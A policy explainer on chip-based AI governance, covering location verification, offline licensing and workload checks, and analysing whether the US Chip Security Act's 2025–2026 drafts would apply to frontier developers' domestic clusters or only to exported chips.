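# Whether chip-based AI governance would bind frontier developers at home or only chips sent abroad

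## AI chips, the checks proposed for them, and what it means to be bound

Chip-based AI governance is a group of proposals for regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. A government or an outside auditor would use features of a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) or its enclosure to verify where the chip is or what it is computing, and under some designs to limit either. Researchers call such a feature a hardware-enabled mechanism. The proposals respond to two different concerns. US officials want to keep advanced chips out of China, while researchers who fear what the most capable AI models might do want a way to check on the companies that build them, many of which train them in the United States.

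Hardware is an attractive point of control because it is hard to copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that data and algorithms spread around the world at almost no cost, while chips have to be manufactured and shipped. Few companies can do this. Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML is a leading supplier of fabrication machines. High-end AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could exclude phones and laptops.

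### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Both perform many multiplications and additions in parallel, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, link many thousands of chips into a cluster through fast networks, because one chip is far from enough to train such a model. Each chip handles part of the model or of the training data, and the chips exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so slow links slow down training even when the chips are fast.

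The usual unit for comparing clusters is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at about 100,000 of these units and forecast 1.4 million for a single site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest sites by electrical power, all in the United States: New Carlisle in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts; Colossus 2 at 946; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824, slightly more than the average draw of the city of San Diego. A site of that size can run many jobs at once for several users, so its power supply alone is not enough to tell whether anyone is training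 a frontier model there.

### What an export control does

The US rules that now bear most directly on these chips are export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 734* defines three relevant activities. An export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A chip can therefore undergo a transfer without leaving its rack if a new company takes it over. When the regulations require a licence for one of these activities, the parties must get BIS's permission first.

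American export jurisdiction is much wider than the licence requirements. Every item inside the United States is "subject to the EAR", as is every US-origin item anywhere in the world. So are some goods that foreign factories make with specified American technology or software, so a processor made in Taiwan can come under US rules without ever entering the United States. But an item can be subject to the EAR and need no licence. The regulations also state that moving items within the United States, such as trucking chips from California to Texas, is not an export.

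*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way to find out who was holding exported chips. Most of the current interest in location checks comes from cases like this one.

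### Location verification

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is, but by itself it doesn't prevent anything. Satellite positioning can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. The more promising method relies on delay. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

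Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometres per second, which is 200 kilometres per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance D between chip and landmark, in kilometres, is

D = 200 × T

Suppose the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its challenge. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

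The result is only a maximum distance, because a chip in the next room could be answering over a congested line. Internet traffic also takes detours. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 kilometres apart, and a landmark timing that packet would have to allow for the longer distance. Even so, a maximum is often enough to answer the export-control question. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the nearest part of mainland China is some 2,000 kilometres away, and the round trip through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out mainland China. It does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore is only about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. Several landmarks in different places narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

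Someone can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as suspicious. Making it look nearer is harder. Radio and satellite links carry signals at close to 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious verifier would use that speed instead, and the 10-millisecond reply would then prove only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. IAPS found that chips whose owners report their location truthfully might fail this stricter test more than half the time. The more serious weakness is that an owner who manages to extract the chip's key can load it onto another device near the landmark, which can then reply in the chip's place.

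The exchange does not depend on what the chip is computing, so a chip training a frontier model would send the same signed reply after the same delay as a chip modelling the weather. The positions of thousands of chips together might reveal a cluster, but IAPS considers that impractical unless the error is no more than several kilometres. The best published methods get their median error under 10 kilometres only where landmarks are plentiful.

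### Offline licensing

Offline licensing controls whether a chip runs and how fast. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed it for AI chips in 2024, and O'Gara and colleagues explain its three components. The first is a licence, a cryptographic key that permits a set amount of computing and is unrelated to an export licence. The second is a meter on the chip that counts the work done. Clock cycles could be the unit, because they are easy to count and track fairly well the number of operations in a training run. The third is a throttle, which slows the chip or shuts it down when the allowance runs out, until the operator installs a new licence. The chip checks the issuer's signature itself, so the scheme can work offline. Each licence is tied to one device and has a higher serial number than the last, so the operator cannot share it between chips or use it twice.

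The issuer learns little from this beyond how much computing it has authorised, and its power lies in refusing to renew the licence. CNAS (2024) suggested using such licences as a backstop to other checks, for instance when an owner refuses to take part in legally required verification. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock features of processors that customers own. An attacker would target the meter or the throttle, and O'Gara and colleagues note that switching off the power may make tampering easier.

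### Limits on linking chips

Frontier training needs fast links between many chips, so limiting those links could block it while leaving smaller uses alone. The fixed set, the other design in the 2024 RAND report, relies on such a limit. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod where they communicate at full speed, and restricts their bandwidth to anything outside it. An owner could buy a hundred pods and still struggle to train one large model across them. O'Gara and colleagues discuss both this design and an adjustable cap, under which chips authenticate one another before exchanging data and accept only a certain number of partners. A regulator or other trusted party could raise or lower that number later.

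The fixed set is simpler but harder to maintain, since chips in large clusters fail regularly and need replacing. Both designs also depend on slow links staying useless for large-scale training, and developers have their own reasons to get better at training across distant sites. Breaking the mechanism on a few devices is far easier than breaking it on every chip, and those few can carry averaged updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

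### Workload verification

Workload verification checks what chips are used for. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that an inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace on the chips that performed them. Ordinary inspection is therefore not enough, and the evidence has to come from the hardware as the work happens.

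O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of detail in these checks. The least detailed is accounting, in which a chip produces signed measurements of how much it has computed. Classification goes further and infers the type of work, since a frontier training run has a recognisable pattern of steady, heavy use and regular traffic between chips. The most detailed checks would prove facts about the model or its data, such as that the developer ran a given safety evaluation, without revealing the model or the data.

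Frontier training runs are so large that even accounting for their computation is difficult. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to do that much, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. A verifier can therefore learn almost nothing from one chip's reading without also knowing which other chips worked on the same model. Developers could exploit this by splitting a run between data centres or providers. A FlexHEG, a proposed secure processor that sits beside the chip, would go beyond accounting and block computations that break agreed rules.

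For all four families, security depends on who holds the chip. CNAS warns that the commercial versions of these features do not generally withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. IAPS would accept much weaker protection against American technology companies than against smugglers or hostile states, because the companies have a great deal to lose if a regulator catches them cheating.

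### Covering, carrying and constraining

Two identical chips from the same production line might end up in different countries, one in Abilene and one in a data centre in Malaysia. Debates about "putting controls on chips" tend to conflate three questions about each chip: whether a rule covers it, whether it carries a mechanism, and whether that mechanism constrains what the owner may do with it.

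Coverage is a matter of law, and whether a chip needs a licence depends on both where it is and who owns it. The Texas chip is subject to the EAR, but its owner can install it, sell it to a neighbour or train on it without an export licence. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule excludes transactions with qualifying end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States, provided the exporter reports them. The Malaysian chip may therefore need no licence either if its owner is an American cloud company.

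A licence requirement does not add anything to the chip itself. On 1 December 2026, Malaysian minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia asked Washington for the names. The rules cover the chips in Malaysia, but nobody can use the hardware to check where they are.

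The chip in Texas may have every component that a location check needs. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity cryptographically, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports such checks, argues that a software update would be enough to add them. If so, a chip can gain a mechanism years after its sale, and two physically identical chips can differ in whether they have one.

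Mechanisms also differ in what they constrain. The location check behind the Chip Security Act, a US bill aimed at smuggling, would not limit what the owner of either chip, in Abilene or Malaysia, could train. It would only make the Malaysian owner more likely to be caught if the chip went to China. A region lock, which disables a chip outside its permitted area, would restrict where the chip works, but this would not affect an American developer with no plans to move its cluster. A cap on the number of chips that can be linked together would, if set low enough, end frontier training in both Abilene and Malaysia.

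Offline licensing could bind the owner of a chip in Malaysia but not the owner of an identical chip in Texas. BIS already controls software keys that let a user run or renew hardware as strictly as it controls the hardware itself, and the wording of that rule appears to cover offline licences. An American issuer might therefore need the government's permission to renew the Malaysian chip's licence, and if BIS imposed a new export licence requirement after the sale, it would also apply to later renewals. Sending an equivalent key to an American company in Texas is not an export.

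Chip-based governance would bind the companies that train frontier models in Texas, Tennessee and Indiana only if a rule covered chips at home, those chips carried a mechanism, and a limit applied to training. The question is whether current proposals would meet these conditions for domestic chips or only for chips sent abroad.

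## What the proposed rules cover: chips abroad, chips at home and chips in allied countries

The Chip Security Act, the leading chip-security proposal in the US Congress, would cover chips abroad but not chips in the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025, and congressional leaders now plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The bill's main mandate would cover an American developer's cluster in Norway, though the developer could probably comply by periodically attesting that it still has all its chips. No version of the mandate would cover the same developer's cluster in Texas.

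### How the text changed

In its original form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before anyone exported them, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. Cotton's companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), has the same scope. Neither bill had an exemption for domestic chips, but the requirement didn't cover them, because installing a chip in the United States is not an export, a re-export or a foreign transfer.

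The original bills could also have led to stronger checks. They would have required Commerce to assess further mechanisms within a year, including workload verification and ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. These mechanisms could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. If the Secretary judged a mechanism suitable, Commerce would have had to require it, but only on chips going abroad or changing hands there. A Secretary worried about frontier training could therefore have imposed workload checks on new chips for an American company's foreign clusters, but not on its clusters at home.

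The U.S. House of Representatives' draft substitute of 15 July 2025, also titled the *Chip Security Act* (2025), removed workload verification from the list of methods to study. It extended the first deadline to a year and defined chip security mechanisms to include site audits and company certifications. It also added "rules of construction", clauses on how to interpret the Act. These addressed kill switches and geofencing (locking a chip to a region) but not chips in the United States.

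The next month's draft came closest to covering domestic chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which Huizenga drafted for that year's defence bill, limited its first mandate to exports and foreign transfers, as before. But its clause on stronger mechanisms directed Commerce to require them on "any covered integrated circuit product" and dropped the words about export. The natural reading is still that the clause covered only exports, since it upgraded mechanisms that only exported chips had to have, but a Commerce Secretary could have argued that it covered domestic chips too.

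On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), describes the bill as establishing mechanisms for "advanced chips we export abroad". The provisions that Rehman (2026) quotes from the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* apply only to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad, and the clause on stronger mechanisms now has the same limit.

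Huizenga then offered the bill as an amendment to the House defence bill on 28 June 2026. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), expressly exempts chips in the United States. None of the 2025 texts contains this exemption, so the drafters added it between 29 August 2025 and 28 June 2026.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
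|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mandate limited to exports, re-exports and foreign transfers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for that mandate | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Workload verification among the methods to study | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company certifications or attestations listed as a mechanism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce's duty to require stronger mechanisms it has identified | Must | Must | Must | May |
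| Express exemption for chips in the United States | No | No | No | Yes |

The mandate never covered domestic chips, so the late exemption changed less than it might seem to. Other edits did more to limit how far the bill could extend. By June 2026, the purposes of the later assessment no longer included an open-ended reference to any national security objective. The new purposes were mostly catching smugglers and complying with export law, along with preserving US technology leadership and addressing industry feedback. Commerce may still study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could include workload verification, but an American company training a model on its own chips is not an unauthorised user.

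### What the June 2026 text requires

Huizenga's amendment applies to chips, computers and similar products in specified export-control categories if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. Within a year of enactment, Commerce must require a mechanism on every covered product that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the product has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds.

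The word "mechanism" is broader here than in most of the technical literature. The definition lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks of the delay-based kind, run from a trusted landmark server through software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

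Commerce could meet the mandate with any of these. A chip could therefore comply with the Chip Security Act without a hardware-enabled mechanism or even new software. Rehman, who wants a stricter law, criticises the audit option because the inspections are only "periodic". An owner who knew the date could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived.

Commerce may also vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party", according to the risk of diversion, national security interests and foreign policy. It could require landmark checks from a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia and accept an annual attestation from Microsoft. On its face, this power lets Commerce choose different mechanisms but not excuse a friendly country or company from having one. There are two ways around that requirement, though.

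The first mandate applies only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce must send to Congress within 210 days. The March text that Rehman quotes required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", so the June wording gives Commerce more say over the extent of its own duty. Commerce may also waive any requirement, but only if it finds that the mechanisms would unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver.

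If the bill became law in late December 2026, Commerce's recommendations would be due in July 2027 and its final rule by December 2027. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due a year after that, and Commerce could then require them within the following two years. Rehman notes that in the worst case, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. Commerce could also decide never to require them. The March text also required the final rule to make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's status. The June text made this requirement optional, as something the rule "may include".

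### Removing a mandate without imposing a ban

The June amendment has a list of things that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to do. They include:

- requiring mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing;
- mandating a location check that needs physical changes to hardware;
- applying any of the Act's requirements to covered chips in the United States.

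Under this wording, the Act does not oblige Commerce to require measures such as kill switches, but it does not ban them either. A ban would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require". Another item on the list preserves the Secretary's enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute, and under every other law. So if another statute allowed the government to put checks on chips in Texas, the Chip Security Act would not take that power away.

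How much this matters depends on whether the Act itself grants the missing power. It might for exported chips, because Commerce has to pick a mechanism, the definition ends with a catch-all, and a lock that stops a chip from working in China arguably shows that a working chip is not there. The counter-argument is that the mandate is for verification, and that a list naming kill switches and geofencing is good evidence that Congress did not want Commerce to use the Act for them. Courts might rarely get to settle the point, because the amendment would bring these rules under section 1762 of the 2018 statute, which exempts export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court.

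The amendment neither directs nor forbids checks on chips in the United States, but the lack of a ban makes little practical difference. Every requirement in the amendment depends on an export, a re-export or a foreign transfer, so a Secretary who wanted checks on domestic clusters would need another source of authority. Existing export regulations are unlikely to provide it because they don't cover domestic shipments.

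The 2025 drafts ruled out any mandate for "hardware-based" location verification, a term that might have covered checks relying on a security component already inside the chip. The June text rules out only a mandate for location checks that need physical changes, so firmware that uses the chip's existing keys to answer a landmark server would be acceptable.

### Which clusters the mandate would reach

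The mandate does not apply to **a US developer's cluster in Texas**, whether the developer owns the chips or rents them from an American cloud company. The exemption has some practical effect because chips often cross borders on their way to an American data centre. For example, a manufacturer might ship chips from Taiwan to Mexico, where another company builds them into servers for Texas. If the chips are subject to US export rules, that shipment is probably a re-export, which the mandate would cover. Once the servers reach Texas, the exemption means that Commerce has no duty to keep applying the requirements. The same would be true of chips that an American company brought home from Norway.

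The provision on records lets Commerce keep a record of covered products that includes the location and current user of "each such product", and that sentence does not limit the record to exports. But Commerce's power to demand information for the record covers people involved with chips going abroad, and the examples in the text concern users outside the United States. Commerce could perhaps list domestic chips whose owners volunteered the information, but it would struggle to use this provision to compel them. Rehman points out that even the record of exported chips is optional.

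The mandate applies to a US developer's cluster in Norway or the United Arab Emirates. American ownership does not exempt the cluster, but it does change the mechanism likely to be used. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary may attest that it can account for its chips if Commerce accepts its certification that it keeps continuous and secure control over them, including their operation, repair and disposal. A developer that runs its own data centre could probably meet that test. If the developer rents capacity from a Norwegian or Emirati operator, the operator has physical control, and the attestation would be harder to justify.

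Commerce could also accept attestations for Norway but ask for audits or landmark checks in the UAE if it thought the risk of diversion was higher there. A company could still run the largest training job in the world at its Norwegian site and truthfully attest that every chip was in its rack.

**Google's TPUs in a foreign Google data centre.** Google designs these chips, contracts out their fabrication and uses many of them itself. The mandate can apply without a sale, because moving a chip from the United States to Finland is an export even if Google owns it throughout, and sending one to Finland from a factory in Taiwan can be a re-export. The July and August 2025 drafts would have covered only products "marketed for" AI data centres, which gave Google room to argue that a chip built for its own use was not on the market. The June text appears to close that gap by covering chips that a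 company designs *or* markets for data centres.

Google would be responsible as the designer, because the amendment excludes companies that only fabricate chips. It would also own and operate the data centre, which makes it a near-ideal candidate for self-attestation. Google could meet the whole requirement through its own inventory system, with no outside party checking the chips electronically.

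A British developer, or a French one such as Mistral, would come under the mandate if it bought American chips for a data centre in its own country. The amendment does not exempt allies or mention them as a category. Commerce could give Mistral a light mechanism because France is a low-risk destination, but Washington would make that decision.

The attestation route is less certain for such a company than for an American competitor, which has a clear path in the text. The 2025 drafts allowed certifications only from US-headquartered entities and their subsidiaries. The June text adds any entity that the Secretary finds reliable, which seems to include foreign companies, but the condition that follows still refers only to control by a US-headquartered entity or its subsidiaries. Under a literal reading, a French developer could make the attestation but could not satisfy the condition for its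 own cluster. The drafters may have meant the condition to apply only when the attesting company is American. Even if they did not, Commerce could accept a French attestation under the catch-all, but the French company would still depend on a favourable interpretation.

How the rules treat a developer depends more on where it is headquartered than on where its researchers work. If Google ran a cluster in Britain for DeepMind, its London-based AI subsidiary, it could use the American route. An independent British developer with identical chips in Britain would need the Secretary to judge it reliable, or would have to accept another mechanism.

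It is also unclear whether the requirement would apply to clusters that are already running. The May and July 2025 texts required a mechanism "before" a chip's export or transfer, so they would not have covered installed chips until their user or use changed. The June text refers to any product "that is exported", with no "before". It still reads more naturally as applying to future shipments, because a duty as large as retrofitting chips across Europe would probably be stated explicitly. But Commerce would gain an express power to verify the ownership and location of chips that companies have already sent abroad.

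The mandate does not apply when a Chinese firm rents chips in the United States, because the chips stay in the country and the exemption covers them. A location check would correctly place them in Virginia or Ohio even while a customer in Shanghai used them to train a model. Under the June text, Commerce's initial study would cover chips that someone has illegally "accessed", but the mechanisms the text goes on to require need only detect diversion.

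The mandate would miss the same customer in a Malaysian data centre, as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act would at least require somebody to account for the hardware there, but it would not require this for chips in the United States.

The mandate applies to exported chips, so it covers American companies when they build abroad as well as foreign developers. The American companies have an advantage in how they can comply. Commerce's November 2026 licence rule favours them more strongly through its exclusion for qualifying American-owned users.

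### Where the bill stands

Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by 5 December 2026, and negotiators had not published the final wording of the defence bill. The June text, including its exemption for chips in the United States, might therefore still be changed or dropped.

The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, before mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. It is unclear whether the House-passed bill contains Huizenga's amendment. He submitted it to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may vote on, so the June text is evidence only of what he wanted the House to adopt.

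In the Senate, the bill's supporters used a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble before a vote. In mid-July the package was set to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill over its cost and the war with Iran. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China's government objected to the chip measures within days.

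Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee has jurisdiction over export controls. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

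Faisal's account suggests that the negotiated version has the same basic scope as the June amendment. It would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that companies ship abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the package, described its aim similarly, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". These descriptions leave some details unclear, such as whether a French company can attest for itself.

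The president would also have to sign the bill. In July the administration had not taken a public position on the three measures. On 21 November, PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the proper restrictions were already in place. He was talking about sales to China, which one of the accompanying bills would restrict directly, so his comment is weaker evidence of the administration's position on the Chip Security Act than on that bill.

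### The other bills in the package

The two accompanying bills also do not cover American developers' domestic clusters, and neither is mainly about checks attached to chips. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced with Warren and others, covers licences to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips. According to Faisal, the version in the defence package would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also has a provision against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. That would address the customer in Malaysia whom the Chip Security Act misses, but, on Faisal's description, it would not address one who rents chips in the United States.

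Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered a related licensing amendment to the House defence bill. It defines an "allied country" by reference to a list in the export regulations that includes Britain, France and Norway (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Huizenga's amendment has no such definition, which makes it harder to argue that its drafters meant to exempt allied developers from chip security mechanisms.

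The third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns the machines that make chips. Its full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). According to Faisal, it would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. It would pressure allied countries as suppliers to China but create no check on how their AI developers use chips. Outside the package, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and an original cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, has planned a bill on licensing.

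### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia set its own requirement for some foreign customers before Congress acted. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal reports can track processors for US government audits. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, noted that the announcement came just before Nvidia's newly reinstated chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) also described the change as expanding restrictions on sales to foreign nations. Two weeks before the announcement, Commerce had issued an interim rule that Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*,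 called the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Nvidia's policy may prove more demanding than the Chip Security Act for the companies the policy covers. Commerce could satisfy the Act with audits or attestations and would have until late 2027 to issue its final rule. Nvidia is requiring a particular piece of software as a condition of business, which it can do without waiting for a regulation. But it can also drop the condition later, and it cannot set conditions for Google's TPUs or any other company's chips.

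The two scopes only partly overlap. A French neocloud would come under both. A French developer that bought Nvidia chips for its own data centre would come under the Act but might escape the software requirement, because it is not a neocloud. An American developer renting from the French neocloud would be using tracked chips, but neither rule would cover its Nvidia chips in Texas.

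## Whether a mechanism can be confined to exported chips

A bill can limit its requirements to exported chips, but Nvidia processors in Texas and Norway are usually the same product. There are three ways to confine a check to the chips abroad. The designer can make a separate version for export, or put the feature in every chip and activate it only abroad. Regulators can also leave the chip unchanged and rely on audits, company attestations and software that owners install. Any of these can spare American owners an obligation, but they differ in cost, in what they leave inside American owners' hardware, and in how hard it would be for a later government to extend the checks to domestic chips.

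### A separate version for export

Nvidia and AMD have already made less powerful chips, the H20 and the MI308, to fit US limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for both. Nvidia then expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, and AMD one of up to about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). These sums show what a company can lose by holding stock for one market when the rules for that market change, not what it costs to design a second chip. A single secure version sold to every permitted country would carry less of this risk, because the seller could redirect unsold stock from one country to another, for example from Malaysia to Norway.

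A cheaper option is to use one design for all chips and permanently disable the security feature in those meant for American customers. Chipmakers already disable parts of a chip at the factory to sell one design as several products. But the designer would still have to forecast demand for two versions, and a cloud company could no longer move servers freely between its American and foreign sites.

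Omitting the mechanism from American chips, or permanently disabling it, would pose the least risk to their owners, since attackers could not exploit it. A future government that wanted checks at home would have to wait for owners to replace their chips. But the American version would be just as fast as the exported one and have no check, so smugglers would have a good reason to buy it.

### One chip, with the feature activated abroad

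Activating a feature selectively costs much less. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware for delay-based location checks would cost under $1 million, and the network of landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using firmware updates for a wider set of features, including periodic authorisation and lists of the approved chips that a chip may connect to.

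The difficulty is deciding when to activate the feature. A chip cannot detect that it has crossed a border unless something is already checking its location, so a check that is off in the United States will not turn itself on when the chip arrives in Thailand. Somebody has to activate it based on a sales record, an export licence or a contract, and a smuggler will avoid creating any of these. Running the check everywhere and acting only on results from abroad would avoid this problem, but it would also mean checking chips in the United States.

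The risk to American owners depends on which feature is dormant in their chips. A location check that relies on replies to a landmark server reveals little, because it can place a chip only within tens to hundreds of miles, according to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress think tank. A dormant shutdown function would be more dangerous, because anyone who stole the signing key could use it in Texas even if the law had never activated it there. Nvidia objects to kill switches partly because they would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar criticism of chips that inspect their own computations, calling this at the very least a "government-mandated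 security vulnerability". That criticism applies much less to a location check, which does not need to read the owner's work.

Of the three approaches, this one makes it easiest to extend technical checks to American chips later. The hardware would already be in place, so the government would need legal authority and a software update. It could also move from checking location to restricting use, but that would take longer. Burga expects some of the stronger mechanisms to need years of research before they are secure.

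### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the best available test of selective activation because it began as an option for any customer and is now mandatory for some foreign ones. Nvidia has confirmed only some of what the press has reported about how it works.

In December 2025, a Reuters story carried by The Standard cited unnamed sources as saying that Nvidia had built technology that could indicate which country a chip was in. They said Nvidia had demonstrated it privately and would offer it as an optional software update. It would use the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing and allow a chip's hardware and firmware to be verified as genuine. An unnamed Nvidia official said the software would time communications with Nvidia's servers to estimate location about as precisely as other internet-based services. It would come first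 to Blackwell chips, which have more security features for this kind of verification than earlier generations.

Nvidia was more guarded in its public announcement that month. It described an opt-in service that customers install to monitor the health and inventory of a fleet of chips. The software could read data but not change how a chip operated. Nvidia did not mention timing signals or identifying the country a chip was in, and it said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could determine location.

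The general release in May 2026 confirmed the use of confidential-computing technology. According to Nvidia, an agent program on the server collects measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration, daily or on demand. The GPU signs them with a certificate held on the device, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. This shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not where the chip is. The signed check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, while owners of older Hopper chips get only the monitoring.

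Nvidia confirmed the location function on 30 November 2026, when it announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds. It said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Three days later, Huang told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the company had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. Neither statement explains how the software determines location. Avellar and Grunewald treat the timing method as confirmed, but the detailed account of it comes from the official who spoke to Reuters.

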